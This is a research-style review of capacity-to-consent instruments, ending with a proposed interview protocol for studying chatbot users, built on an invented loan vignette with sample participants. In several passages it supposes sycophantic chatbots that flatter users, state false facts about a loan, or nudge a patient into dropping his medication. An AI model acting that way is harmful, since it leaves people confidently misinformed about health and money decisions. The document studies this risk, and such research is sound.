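An experiment that used each participant's own treatment decision would compare very different tasks. One person might be deciding about an anticoagulant and another about spinal surgery. If the surgical patient scored lower after a chat, the chat might have confused her, or surgery might be harder to understand. Random assignment would even out these differences in difficulty on average, but they would still make a small effect harder to detect. Researchers would also have to write a separate disclosure and scoring key for every decision.

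A vignette, a short description of an invented case, avoids both problems. The best-known vignette instrument is the Capacity to Consent to Treatment Instrument (CCTI), which has one vignette about a brain tumour and another about a blocked heart. The interviewer presents the symptoms and two possible treatments aloud and in writing, takes the text away and then asks a standard list of questions (Fowler, Marotta and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability of self‐report versus the capacity to consent to treatment instrument*).

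CCTI scores are not interchangeable with MacCAT-T scores. To assess appreciation, a CCTI interviewer asks about planning for the long-term results of a choice, whereas a MacCAT-T interviewer asks whether the person doubts the diagnosis or the treatment. Moye and colleagues explain that CCTI raters score reasoning by counting the rational reasons a person gives. Counting lets scores vary more among healthy adults, though it may also favour talkative people. The CCTI also scores whether a person makes the "reasonable choice". Researchers should leave that score out of any measure of capacity, since an unwise choice does not prove incapacity.

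Taking away the text makes the CCTI partly a memory test. Moye and colleagues cite research in which people did better when they could keep the consent form and refer to it. They also describe an experiment in which people were less likely to choose surgery when they heard that 10% of patients die from it than when they heard that 90% survive. A researcher who compares chatbot users with leaflet readers should therefore give everyone the same vignette in the same words, and let either everyone or no one keep it.

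The main drawback of a vignette is that it weakens the test of appreciation. The man might agree that an imaginary 68-year-old with an irregular heartbeat needs an anticoagulant, and still not believe that he needs one himself. Kato and colleagues chose a real decision because people with dementia may struggle to enter into an invented situation, or may be frightened by it. Healthy adults would find it easier to imagine the situation, but they would still know that they don't have the tumour it describes.

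One compromise is to recruit only people who face the same real decision, such as whether to keep taking an anticoagulant. Another is to use the MacCAT-T questions with an invented case. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* took this approach, with a simulated choice between two treatments. The MacCAT-CR and the UBACC have the advantage of concerning a real decision that every participant shares, whether to join a study, but that is probably not what most people ask a chatbot about.

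Vignettes can also cover decisions outside medicine. The Hopemont Capacity Assessment Interview has two vignettes about treatment and two about money. In the Short Portable Assessment of Capacity for Everyday Decision Making, people consider an everyday problem and compare two ways of dealing with it. These would be better models than medical vignettes for a study of people who ask a chatbot about a pension.

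### What the reviews found

A 2006 review compared 23 instruments for assessing consent to treatment or research. All 15 treatment instruments measured understanding, but only nine appeared to measure all four abilities. Most of the instruments tested for agreement between raters reached 0.80, a common standard for clinical use. Only four of the 15 had data on whether people scored similarly when retested. The reviewers found no data on whether instruments that let users write their own disclosure gave comparable results when different people wrote it. Most of the treatment instruments required substantial training, and few had a detailed manual.

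Little has improved since then. *Assessment of decisional capacity* (Kupsch, Gather and colleagues, 2025) also found 23 instruments, but a different set, because it only included consent to treatment. Most had figures for agreement between raters but little other evidence of reliability. The instruments also define appreciation differently. Some cover whether a person acknowledges the illness and the treatment options, some cover whether the person can anticipate the consequences of a decision, and several cover both. Two studies that use different instruments could therefore both be right even if they report opposite effects of chatbots on "appreciation".

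Remote testing is rare. Mather and colleagues identified 18 measures of healthcare decision-making ability, and in the studies they reviewed, researchers gave the MacCAT-T and the CCTI only in person. The questions don't seem to require the interviewer to be in the same room, so a video call would probably work, but researchers would need to check that it gives similar scores. A written online version would be cheaper, but an interviewer couldn't ask follow-up questions to find out whether a vague answer reflects confusion or just brevity.

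Some researchers let people rate their own ability instead. Fowler and colleagues compared such ratings with CCTI scores in patients with metastatic cancer. Mather and colleagues report that the two agreed poorly, especially in patients with impaired capacity. Self-ratings would be a particularly bad choice for studying chatbots, since a chatbot might make people more confident without making them better at deciding.

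The Adult Decision-Making Competence scale avoids this problem and works online without an examiner. Its tasks test, for instance, whether people judge risks consistently and whether the wording of a problem changes their answers. Of the abilities that a capacity interview assesses, these tasks come closest to measuring reasoning, so they could supplement the interview but not replace it.

### Informed choice and pressure

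Capacity is only one condition of valid consent, and most capacity instruments barely measure the others. The usual alternative is a questionnaire in which people rate their own decision. In *Adequacy of measures of informed consent in medical practice*, Sherman, Kilby and colleagues (2021) found 16 self-report scales. Nine covered the information patients received, seven covered their comprehension of it and five covered whether they chose voluntarily, but none covered all three. The best scale scored 8 out of 16 for quality.

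One of them, the Decisional Conflict Scale, measures how uncertain people feel about a decision. Its 16 statements include "I feel I have made an informed choice", and stronger agreement means less conflict. Scores are fairly stable over two weeks, with a correlation of at least 0.78. But Sherman and colleagues note that none of the higher-rated comprehension scales checks whether people's knowledge is accurate. A sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with its users more than the facts warrant, could leave the man misinformed but very sure of himself, and his decisional conflict score would then be low.

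The scales for voluntariness are no better suited to the purpose. Most measure how confident people are, or how much control they have or want. The higher-rated ones do not cover undue pressure from medical staff. The Decision Evaluation Scales do include the statement "I feel pressure from others in making this decision", and Kupsch and colleagues found two capacity instruments that cover pressure, the Competency Interview Schedule and the Swiss U-Doc. A researcher could borrow these items, but would have to mention the chatbot explicitly, because a user may not think of it as one of the "others". Someone who depends on a chatbot may also not experience its urging as pressure.

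Checklists for undue influence rely less on what the person notices. Lawyers and clinicians developed them mainly for elder abuse and disputed wills. Herrmann, Whaley and colleagues (2021) describe one from California in *Susceptibility to Undue Influence*. A social worker uses it to record the client's vulnerability, the influencer's power and tactics, and any unfair outcome. They knew of no study that had tested the validity or reliability of this checklist or any other formal tool for undue influence. Some items, such as isolation and dependence, could apply to a chatbot user, but others could not, such as whether the influencer arranged the appointment with the lawyer. A researcher could use a checklist to decide what to ask about, but not to produce a score.

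### Comparing the instruments

The MacCAT-T interview is probably the best starting point for most studies of chatbot users, with the same decision for every participant and a disclosure hard enough to spread out the scores. Researchers could add the CCTI's count of reasons and a few separate questions about pressure. They would still have to rewrite some items for conversations with AI and check whether the scores reflect capacity. The table's entries on online use and ceiling effects are partly estimates, because researchers have mostly tested these instruments in person and on patients.

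| Instrument | Abilities covered | Time | Rater training | Online use | Expected ceiling in healthy adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacCAT-T | All four | 15–20 minutes | Substantial | Probably by video call | High for choice and appreciation; adjustable for understanding |
| MacCAT-CR | All four | About 20 minutes | Substantial | Probably by video call | High |
| UBACC | Understanding, appreciation, a little reasoning | Under 5 minutes | Moderate | Good by video call; written version needs testing | Very high |
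| ACE | Mainly understanding and reasoning; appreciation only through delusions or depression | Depends on the decision | Substantial | Probably by video call | High |
| CCTI | All four, plus "reasonable choice" | Probably 20 minutes or more | Substantial | Good by video call, since the vignettes are fixed | High for choice; lower for reasoning |

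## Do capacity scores measure capacity?

Trained raters usually give the same MacCAT-T scores to the same answers. The scores are therefore reliable, but they may not be valid, because raters could also agree on a score that mostly reflects a person's memory or schooling. A researcher who claims that talking to an AI weakened people's capacity needs some reason to think the scores measure capacity. Clinicians and philosophers have argued for decades about whether they do and haven't settled it.

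### No criterion standard

Capacity has no universally trusted measure against which researchers can check a new instrument, so they compare the instrument's scores with experts' judgements of the same patients and treat those judgements as the criterion standard, or gold standard.

Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson (2011), in *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?*, reviewed 43 studies and found nine instruments that researchers had compared with a gold standard. They judged the best available to be the ACE, the Ontario interview about a patient's own treatment decision. Patients who lacked capacity were 8.5 times as likely to fail it as patients who had capacity. The gold standard, as NEJM Clinician notes, was a forensic or expert psychiatric evaluation, so the accuracy of this figure depends on how well those experts judged capacity.

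Ordinary clinicians would be a worse standard. In the studies that Sessums and colleagues reviewed, clinicians rarely called a capable patient incapable, but they recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity. Experienced clinicians also disagree with one another. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (Marson, McInturff and colleagues, 1997), five physicians who had all assessed dementia patients before were shown recorded interviews with 16 healthy older adults and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's. Their agreement was 98% for the healthy adults and 56% for the patients, and Appelbaum cites them for agreeing no more often than chance. In a larger study, five experienced psychiatrists judged 555 recorded interviews with people who had Alzheimer's. Some were stricter than others, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.17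 to 0.64 on the kappa scale.

Court rulings don't provide an easy standard for checking capacity scores either. Kane and colleagues report that professionals disagreed with one another in 15 of 40 capacity disputes before the Court of Protection, and that in another four the judge disagreed with all the professionals. One would expect disagreement in disputed cases, but those are also the cases where a standard would be most useful.

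The 2024 study *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* tested whether doctors agree when they rate the same patient's capacity. Thirty-four Italian outpatients with stable schizophrenia each met a psychiatrist, a forensic psychiatrist, a geriatrician, an anaesthetist and a medico-legal doctor. Each doctor acted out a medical decision from their own field with the patient, then rated the four abilities from 0 to 100. Correlations between pairs of doctors' ratings ranged from −0.01 to 0.65. These figures may overstate the disagreement, because capacity is specific to a decision and some patients may have handled the anaesthetist's scenario better than the geriatrician's.

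The researchers also tried out a new structured interview, the Evaluation of Informed Consent to Treatment (EICT), which asks how people usually deal with health problems instead of asking about one treatment. Its scores correlated with the matching MacCAT-T scores at 0.92 for reasoning, 0.87 for understanding, 0.61 for appreciation and 0.57 for expressing a choice. Correlations with the doctors' ratings ran from −0.17 to 0.69. The two interviews mostly agreed with each other more than doctors agreed with the interview or with other doctors. That might mean that structured interviews detect incapacity better than doctors do, or only that the two interviews ask similar questions.

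The EICT results also show how a check can become circular. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* classed 23 of the 34 patients as unable to consent to treatment, although the researchers had accepted all 34 as able to consent to the study. They had set each cut-off between the average patient's score and the average healthy person's. A patient who scored below a cut-off had therefore answered more like the average patient than the average healthy person, which doesn't mean the patient lacked capacity.

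Defenders of the instruments reply that few psychological tests have a perfect criterion, and that several kinds of evidence can together support a test's validity. This is reasonable, but it leaves researchers a lot of room to interpret conflicting results. In some studies, older patients' scores on the MacCAT-T and similar instruments did not match physicians' judgements, and the researchers concluded that the physicians had overlooked impairment. They may well have been right, since clinicians miss a lot of incapacity. But if researchers assume that physicians are wrong whenever they disagree with a test, physicians' agreement with the test is only weak evidence that it is valid.

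In studies of AI users, expert judgements of capacity would be nearly useless for checking the scores, because experts would probably judge that almost everyone had capacity, leaving few differences to compare with the scores. Experts could instead listen to pairs of recordings and say which person reasoned better, without deciding whether either lacked capacity. Researchers would first have to find out whether experts agreed with each other on these comparisons.

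### Telling groups apart and registering change

Researchers can also check an instrument without relying on anyone's judgment of who has capacity. If it measures capacity, people with an illness that often impairs capacity should score lower than people without it, and scores should rise when people get effective help.

*Testing decision-making competency of schizophrenia participants in clinical trials* (Hostiuc, Rusu and colleagues, 2018) combined 13 studies that gave the MacCAT-CR, the research version of the interview, to people with schizophrenia and people without mental illness. In three of the studies, some participants received an enhanced consent procedure, such as a multimedia presentation. The table shows how many points lower patients scored on average, with 95% confidence intervals.

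| Ability (maximum score) | Gap with standard consent | Gap with enhanced consent |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (26) | 4.43 (3.10 to 5.76) | 2.73 (0.49 to 4.97) |
| Appreciation (6) | 1.17 (0.84 to 1.49) | 0.46 (0.15 to 0.76) |
| Reasoning (8) | 1.29 (0.79 to 1.79) | 0.83 (−0.57 to 2.28) |

With standard consent, patients scored clearly lower on all three abilities, but for expressing a choice the gap was only 0.05 of a point out of 2. This is decent evidence that three of the scales are sensitive to something about schizophrenia. It is weaker evidence that they measure capacity, because people with schizophrenia also tend to do worse on tests of memory and attention, and often have less schooling.

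Hostiuc and colleagues conclude that enhanced consent significantly narrows the gaps in understanding and appreciation. Their figures support this better for appreciation than for understanding, where the two intervals overlap a good deal. Only 102 patients received enhanced consent, and they may have been less ill than the other patients. The gap in reasoning narrowed partly because the healthy group given enhanced consent had a lower average score (5.63) than the healthy group given standard consent (6.18).

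The contrast is much smaller in mild illness. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, gave the MacCAT-T to 30 people with early Alzheimer's and 30 healthy adults in Germany. Only understanding scores distinguished the groups, at 5.08 out of 6 for the patients and 5.50 for the healthy adults. Appreciation averaged 3.97 out of 4 in the patients and 4.00 in the healthy adults. Reasoning scores were 7.27 and 7.53 out of 8.

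Early Alzheimer's may impair appreciation and reasoning even though this study didn't detect it. The researchers calculated that the study had only an 18% chance of detecting a difference in appreciation as small as the one they observed. More than half of the patients had been to university, compared with 13% of the healthy group, which could have hidden some impairment. An earlier study using the CCTI, which uses invented cases, did find weaker appreciation and reasoning in mild Alzheimer's. Its patients may have been more impaired, or the two instruments may measure different things under the same names.

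The difference in understanding is also hard to interpret. Patients' understanding scores correlated at 0.61 with how many animals they could name in a minute and at 0.42 with how well they remembered a word list. Understanding includes remembering the facts long enough to decide, but someone who followed the explanation could still score low because they had trouble recalling it.

Vossberg and colleagues also tried to raise the scores. They showed 14 of the patients a brain scan, a diagram of the drug's effects and the medicine in its box. These patients averaged 4.85 for understanding, against 5.27 for the 16 who had only the ordinary interview, a difference that could easily be chance. The scan and the diagram may have been too complicated, and the groups were too small to rule out a benefit. Still, the patients who tried the aids beforehand had all rated them helpful, so similar ratings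 from chatbot users are not good evidence that they understand what they read.

In the German study, the average appreciation score differed by 0.03 of a point between people with a brain disease and people without one, so an hour with a chatbot is unlikely to change it noticeably. A study that found no effect on appreciation would mean very little unless the researchers had already shown that their questions could detect a change in healthy adults. They could test this for understanding by giving some people a deliberately muddled explanation and checking that their scores fall. A test for appreciation is harder to devise, because researchers would need an accepted way of making healthy people believe, briefly and harmlessly, that a risk doesn't apply to them.

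The healthy group's perfect scores may also be partly due to the invented situation, since people who don't have Alzheimer's can easily accept having it in a hypothetical scenario.

### When disagreement is a failure of appreciation

Suppose a patient refuses a life-saving treatment because he has a paranoid delusion that his doctors mean to harm him with it. Banner and Szmukler (2013), in *‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, point out that the standard criteria let clinicians argue either way about his capacity. They could argue that he has capacity because his refusal follows logically from what he believes, so there seems to be nothing wrong with how he decides. They could also argue that he lacks it because he can't see that the belief is false or that refusing may kill him, and so doesn't appreciate his situation.

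Assessors can often decide that a patient lacks capacity without judging the patient's beliefs or reasoning. In one study, 60% of the recently admitted psychiatric inpatients who lacked capacity plainly failed to understand or retain the information, or could not make a choice. For the other 40%, the assessors presumably had to consider what the patients believed and how they weighed the information. They could not treat everyone who disagreed with a doctor as lacking capacity, because patients often have good reason to doubt a diagnosis, particularly in psychiatry.

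Banner and Szmukler borrow an idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson to distinguish doubters from people with delusions. Davidson imagined an interpreter trying to understand someone who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together (coherence) and are mostly true of the world they share (correspondence). Davidson called this the principle of charity. The speaker can still be wrong about many things, but the interpreter can recognize a mistake only if enough of the speaker's other beliefs make sense.

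A clinician who follows this advice considers how a belief fits with the rest of the patient's life and knowledge. Banner and Szmukler mention a woman who refused a necessary hysterectomy because she believed that she was childless and wanted children. Her refusal was reasonable given that belief, but she had two grown-up children, so the belief clashed with basic facts of her life. By contrast, a man who distrusts anticoagulants because his brother bled to death on one may misjudge his risk, but his belief fits the rest of what he knows.

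This approach openly relies on the clinician's own view of the world, which might seem to let clinicians overrule anyone who sees things differently. Banner and Szmukler reply that clinicians rely on their own view anyway and should admit it, and that they can make sense of someone's beliefs without sharing them. This is convincing advice for conducting an interview, but it helps less with scoring, because two equally charitable interviewers could still disagree about how strange a belief has to be to count against capacity.

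Court judgments are a more concrete guide because judges have to explain what they counted as a failure. *Broad concepts and messy realities* (Kim, Kane and colleagues, 2021) uses nine kinds of explanation that the same team had already found in judgments from England and Wales. The right-hand column below is an estimate of which MacCAT-T scale, if any, would detect each problem.

| Explanation in the judgments | What the person cannot do | MacCAT-T scale |
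|---|---|---|
| Grasping information or concepts | Take in the facts intellectually | Understanding |
| Imagining or abstracting | Consider an option that isn't familiar or present | Reasoning, in part |
| Remembering | Recall facts or events needed for the decision | Understanding, over a few minutes |
| Appreciating | Apply the information to themselves | Appreciation |
| Valuing or caring | Give weight to something that bears on the decision | None |
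| Thinking without impulsiveness | Think the decision through before acting | None |
| Reasoning | Respond flexibly to contrary evidence, or balance pros and cons | Reasoning, mainly the balancing |
| Giving coherent reasons | Explain the choice without contradiction | Reasoning |
| Expressing a stable preference | Keep to one choice over time | Expressing a choice, within one interview |

Judges and expert witnesses interpreted appreciation broadly. Kane and colleagues counted 122 passages about delusions or invented memories, 239 about poor insight into an illness or a need for care, and 247 about other failures to apply information to oneself. Raters following the early MacArthur rule, which marked down only delusional or grossly distorted beliefs, would miss most of what these courts called a failure to appreciate. However, nearly all of these cases involved people with an impairment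 of the mind or brain.

The explanations are easier to tell apart than the legal labels. For eight of the nine explanations, "understand" was one of the two criteria most often attached in judgments. Kim and colleagues propose reserving "understand" for grasping information intellectually and treating appreciation as part of the ability to "use or weigh" it. This distinction would help researchers, who need to know which ability changed. The nine categories are still not perfectly distinct, since two of the study's researchers who independently sorted a sample of passages into them agreed with a kappa of 0.63.

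Chatbots make it harder to use coherence as a test. A sycophantic AI can supply reasons for nearly anything its user already thinks. After a month of such conversations, the man who stopped his anticoagulant might arrive at the interview with beliefs that are consistent with each other but mostly false. An interviewer could ask him whether another 68-year-old with the same heart rhythm should take the tablets. If he says yes but makes an exception of himself because the chatbot told him how fit he sounds, he probably isn't applying the facts to his own case, even though he isn't delusional. If he thinks nobody needs the tablets, he is more likely to be misinformed.

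### Emotion and values

The MacCAT-T has no scale for two of the courts' explanations, valuing and impulsiveness. This fits a long-standing complaint that the four abilities are too cognitive. Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues review the arguments in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (2016). Critics often cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients had fully recovered their intellect, yet they made disastrous everyday decisions because they could not take their feelings into account.

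Strong emotion can also interfere with decision-making. A patient who can't stop crying after a diagnosis may be unable to concentrate on the doctor's explanation, but an ordinary capacity interview would detect this as poor understanding. Cases are harder when the four abilities look intact. The philosopher and psychiatrist Jodi Halpern describes Ms. G, who refused dialysis after her husband told her he was leaving. Halpern thinks despair had fixed Ms. G's view of the future so firmly that no evidence could change it, even though she could still work through the steps of deliberating.

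Depression is probably the best place to look for evidence, because it changes people's feelings but often leaves their understanding intact. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) reports that depressed patients mostly scored well on capacity instruments. In one study of 92 inpatients, 12% had impaired appreciation, 8% impaired reasoning and 5% impaired understanding. In another, none of 40 patients referred for electroconvulsive therapy scored below the midpoint for appreciation. Yet clinicians who combined the MacCAT-T with their own structured judgement found that 31% of 67 depressed inpatients lacked capacity.

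The figures come from different patients, so they aren't directly comparable, and clinicians may have been too quick to see incapacity in people who refused help. Hindmarch and colleagues suspect that the instruments measure appreciation badly in depression. They also describe the philosopher Carl Elliott's argument that a depressed person may fully appreciate a risk but not care about it, which would explain high scores equally well.

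*The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) proposes a fifth ability to cover such people, and divides it into having values, having access to them, reasoning with them and acting on the result. Someone deciding about a flu jab may know every relevant fact, but has no reason to choose either way unless something matters to them, such as their own health or the health of the people they live with.

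Each part can fail separately. A severely depressed patient may not care whether he lives or dies, and so have no relevant values on which to base a choice. A patient who wants treatment may be so afraid of needles that she stops considering anything else she cares about. A man with schizophrenia agrees to a pacemaker when he talks to a reassuring senior cardiologist, then repeatedly refuses when a younger doctor comes to take him to the operating room. Someone with an addiction may decide not to use a drug and then use it anyway, which an interview would miss if it ended once the patient stated a choice.

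An assessor who is looking for damaged values may find them in anyone whose values are unusual. *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making* reports a survey of physicians about patients who preferred assisted suicide to life-saving chemotherapy. Of the physicians, 26% said their own values influenced their judgement of a patient's capacity "rather much" or "very much", and only 22% said there was no influence. These are self-reports, so they may understate the influence.

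Doctors also disagree about capacity in anorexia, which some writers say gives patients "pathological values". *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* reports how physicians in three countries judged the same patient after reading about her. The share who thought she had no capacity ranged from 23% in Japan to 35% in the United States, and most of the others thought her capacity was diminished but sufficient. In each country, more than half of those who found no capacity gave the psychopathology of anorexia as their reason. That comes close to inferring incapacity from the diagnosis, which capacity assessments are supposed to avoid.

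Harcarik and colleagues try to limit the danger by requiring that the impairment be substantial and that some dysfunction of the mind or brain explain it. They also ask whether a person can use values at all, not whether the values are good. Hermann and colleagues raise the related concern that if capacity required a certain amount of feeling, assessors might wrongly fail autistic people who have always made decisions unemotionally. Harcarik's safeguards seem sensible for clinicians, who may end up taking a decision away from someone. But they still depend on the assessor's judgement of what counts as substantial, and nobody has yet turned the ability to value into a scale with known reliability.

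Researchers who study healthy AI users would have to drop the second safeguard and the similar requirement in English law. But little would then stop them from calling any change of values an impairment.

Changes of this kind could still matter a great deal. Suppose the man once took his tablets because he wanted to see his granddaughter grow up. Then, over several months of conversation, a chatbot encouraged him to think that a long life is overrated and that what counts is never feeling like a patient. He can explain the stroke risk, accepts that it applies to him, compares it with his bruises and says clearly that he is stopping the tablets. He would get full marks on every MacCAT-T scale, as he would have before the conversations.

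A researcher could ask people before and after the conversation what matters to them in the decision, and how much. The researcher would need to report the answers separately from the capacity score, because a change in them could be good or bad. Harcarik and colleagues observe that values usually change gradually, so a complete reversal after one evening would be worth investigating. But Hermann and colleagues point out that people near the end of life sometimes revise their values radically, and a good conversation with a person, or perhaps with a chatbot, may help them do it.

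## Rewriting the interview for a conversation with AI

A researcher who wants to give chatbot users a capacity interview will have to write much of it from scratch. Searches of the medical and computing literature found no published study that had used a capacity instrument with people who had been talking to an AI system.

The closest studies don't test whether a conversation with AI impairs a user's capacity to make decisions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores AI assistants' replies to 3,000 simulated requests on whether they support human agency, for example by correcting misinformation or declining to make a major life decision for someone. It didn't test real users. Sharma and colleagues mention compromised decision-making capacity in their scale of users' vulnerability, but they read chat logs and didn't interview anyone. A pilot study at the University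 of California, Los Angeles, *Using AI to simplify informed consent forms*, tests people's comprehension with quizzes, but it compares the original forms with versions rewritten by AI and doesn't examine the effects of a conversation.

This procedure is a proposal. Much of it is adapted from the Assessment of Capacity to Consent to Treatment (ACCT), an interview by Moye and colleagues. The ACCT manual includes every question and sample answers for each score.

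### One decision, one disclosure

Every participant should face the same decision, as in the vignette instruments. A fictitious decision has the advantage that nobody already has an opinion about it. The interview in *Psychosocial Predictors of Healthcare Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults* is about an imaginary patient with a bad knee. Moynihan, O’Reilly and colleagues (2018) wrote three cases, one of them about money, in *An evaluation of functional mental capacity in forensic mental health practice*.

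The decision should also be close. Moye and colleagues found that most reasonably healthy people choose resuscitation if their heart stops, so they rewrote that case to describe someone living in a nursing home after a stroke. If nearly everyone picks the same option for the same obvious reason, their reasoning will look much the same.

Suppose participants imagine that their boiler has broken and a new one costs £3,000. They can take one of the two loans below, or manage with electric heaters, which would add about £60 a month to their winter bills.

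| | Alder loan | Birch loan |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment, for 24 months | £140 | £130 |
| Total if every payment is on time | £3,360 | £3,120 |
| After one late payment | A £15 fee | Every later payment rises to £170 |
| Repaying early | Free | A £100 fee |

Participants imagine the boiler but keep their real income, bills and habits, so the appreciation questions can test them on facts about themselves. For example, a participant may tend to pay bills late, even though the loan is made up.

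The researcher then writes a disclosure and asks experts which facts matter most. Karneboge and colleagues narrowed 36 facts about the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab to seven this way. In the first round, each expert picked the three features of the treatment, two benefits and two risks they considered most important. In the second round, they saw how everyone had voted and picked again. A loan study could use debt advisers as the experts.

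This method can make experts look more unanimous than they are. In the first round only 20% chose the risk of brain swelling or bleeding that causes symptoms, but 81% chose it in the second. Some had presumably changed their minds, and others may have followed the majority. A rarer risk, severe brain haemorrhage, got no votes in the second round. Asking some borrowers as well as advisers would be sensible, much as Moynihan and colleagues had patient advocates review their cases alongside clinicians.

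After the conversation, the interviewer reads the disclosure aloud to everyone, including people in a comparison group who read a leaflet instead. Raters score the answers against the disclosure, whatever the chatbot said. Suppose the chatbot wrongly told someone that Birch's higher payments last only three months. If raters used the chat as their answer key, this person would get full marks for repeating the mistake. People may also learn true things that aren't in the disclosure, such as that late payments can damage a credit record. Mentioning these should not change their score for understanding.

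Before reading the disclosure, the interviewer can ask what the participant already knows about the loans. The answer shows what the conversation taught them, but it isn't an ability score.

### The questions

Each question below earns up to 2 points, with 1 for a vague or partial answer.

| Item | Question | What earns 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding 1 | What would each loan cost you? | Both monthly payments or both totals |
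| Understanding 2 | What happens with each loan if you pay late once? | Both consequences |
| Understanding 3 | Suppose you pay late in month four and never again. Which loan costs more in the end, and why? | Birch, because 20 higher payments remain |
| Appreciation 1 | Which of these risks could affect you, and why do you think so? | A reason from the person's own life that fits the answer |
| Appreciation 2 | What would change your mind about that? | A specific fact that bears on the risk |
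| Reasoning 1 | Why is your choice better for you than the other loan? | A comparison that names a specific difference |
| Reasoning 2 | Can you think of a consequence that you haven't read or heard about today? | One that is plausible, specific and new |
| Choice | What would you do? (asked twice) | The same clear choice both times, or a change with a reason |

Participants answer the first two questions without AI or notes. In the ACCT, people keep a list of the facts in front of them throughout, which suits patients with dementia, but healthy adults could simply read out the answers. For the third question, participants get a calculator and a sheet with the figures. Someone who fails the first two questions but passes the third probably has trouble remembering the facts rather than understanding them. When an answer is wrong, the interviewer records it and then gives the correct one, as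 in the ACCT, so that one mistake doesn't affect later answers.

The clinical questions about appreciation need the most rewriting. An ACCT interviewer asks whether the person doubts that the treatment would help. The manual gives full marks to "No, the doctor is prescribing it and I trust the doctor." If a chatbot replaced the doctor, this rule would reward people for deferring to the chatbot. The manual also gives no points to someone who worries that "the doctor might not be trained right", which would be a sensible worry about a chatbot. In the rewritten version, raters accept either trust or doubt if the person supports it with something from their own life.

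Asking what would change the person's mind helps to separate a considered belief from one that no evidence could shift. The question has to be about the risk, not the choice, because someone whose religion forbids paying interest may say that nothing would make them take either loan and still understand that they might pay late if they took one.

The ACCT's rule for scoring reasoning can be used almost unchanged. A comparison that names a specific difference earns 2 points, while "It's better because my doctor told me so" earns 1. The question about a new consequence is meant to show whether people can reason beyond what the chatbot told them, but a thorough chatbot leaves them fewer new consequences to find. Researchers should therefore report this item separately and count how many consequences each person's chat or leaflet had already covered.

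The interviewer asks the participant to choose before the reasoning questions and again at the end, without reminding them of their first answer. A changed answer does not count against participants who can explain it, because the interview itself may have made them think.

Two further measures are not part of the ability scores. The first is calibration. After each question with a checkable answer, participants say how sure they are, from 0 to 100%. Their overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage they got right. How settled they feel about a decision can't replace this measure. Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, found no significant association between patients' capacity scores and how conflicted they felt.

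The second measure is a pair of questions: how much participants wanted their source of advice to decide, and then how much it did. They could answer both on a scale like the ACCT's, which has five points for how much input people want from their doctor, from 0 ("I want to make the decision myself") to 4 (the doctor decides entirely). Someone who wanted 1 but reports 3 may have felt pressured, while someone who wanted 3 and reports 3 has delegated on purpose, as many competent patients do. Moye and colleagues warn that people who delegate may score lower on capacity interviews simply because they are less interested in deciding for themselves.

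### Making it hard enough for healthy adults

Moye and colleagues wanted the ACCT to be easy and expected most cognitively normal older adults to get full or nearly full marks. That suits a test meant to find people who lack the capacity to decide. Their hardest case, a choice between an artery operation and the amputation of a toe, contains 24 facts. A small healthy group still averaged 3.95 out of 4 on the questions about distrust and 3.89 out of 4 for giving rational reasons. Only understanding left much room for higher scores, with an average of 13.16 out of 16 for the facts about the treatments.

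Scores for understanding may vary more when the facts are real and difficult. Sommerlatte and colleagues used the MacCAT-T to interview 56 people with advanced cancer by telephone, and the patients averaged 3.33 out of 6 for understanding. Vossberg and colleagues' healthy adults, who only had to imagine having Alzheimer's, averaged 5.50. But the cancer patients were seriously ill. They were also interviewed after their doctors had explained the treatment, so their scores partly reflect what the doctors said and how much of it the patients remembered.

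The loan questions use conditional facts and inference to make understanding harder. The question about month four requires participants to combine the late-payment rule with the number of payments left. The Birch loan would cost 4 × £130 + 20 × £170 = £3,920, and the Alder loan £3,360 + £15 = £3,375. A late payment in month four therefore turns Birch's £240 saving into an extra cost of £545. Birch stays cheaper only if the late payment is one of the last seven. Raters don't require the exact figures, because the item would then mostly test arithmetic.

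A pilot with perhaps 40 people from the intended population would show whether the questions are hard enough. As a rule of thumb, researchers could rewrite any question that more than 90% of participants answer perfectly or that almost nobody can answer, and aim for an average score of about two-thirds of the available points. Adding facts can't make the appreciation questions harder. Requiring a reason from the person's own life might lower scores enough, but researchers would need the pilot to find out.

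Another option is a finer scale, such as the one Moynihan and colleagues used to rate each ability from 0 to 100, with a written definition for every ten points. Their 55 patients' scores for the four abilities rose and fell together closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.96 in each case, where 1 would mean that the items were perfectly consistent. They present this as a strength, but it could also mean that the interviewer formed one overall impression of each patient and rated all four abilities to match. That would be a serious problem for a study that needs to detect a change in one ability.

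Making the interview harder also changes what a low score means. Someone who gets the month-four question wrong may still meet any legal standard for the capacity to decide about a loan.

### Two people who make the same choice

Ana and Ben are invented participants who talked to a chatbot about the loans. It recommended Birch to both. It also told Ben that he sounded very organised, and it wrongly said that Birch's higher payments last three months.

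| Item | Ana | Score | Ben | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding 1 | "£140 a month or £130, both for two years." | 2 | "Alder's £140 a month, Birch is £130." | 2 |
| Understanding 2 | "Alder charges £15. Birch puts every payment after that up to £170." | 2 | "£15 with Alder. Birch goes up to £170 for three months." | 1 |
| Understanding 3 | "Birch, because I'd have 20 payments left at the higher price." | 2 | "Alder. It's £10 more every month." | 0 |
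| Appreciation 1 | "I could pay late. My payday moves around and I missed a phone bill in March." | 2 | "None of them. I forget the odd bill, but the AI said I'm organised." | 0 |
| Appreciation 2 | "A whole year of paying everything on time." | 2 | "If the AI told me it had made a mistake." | 1 |
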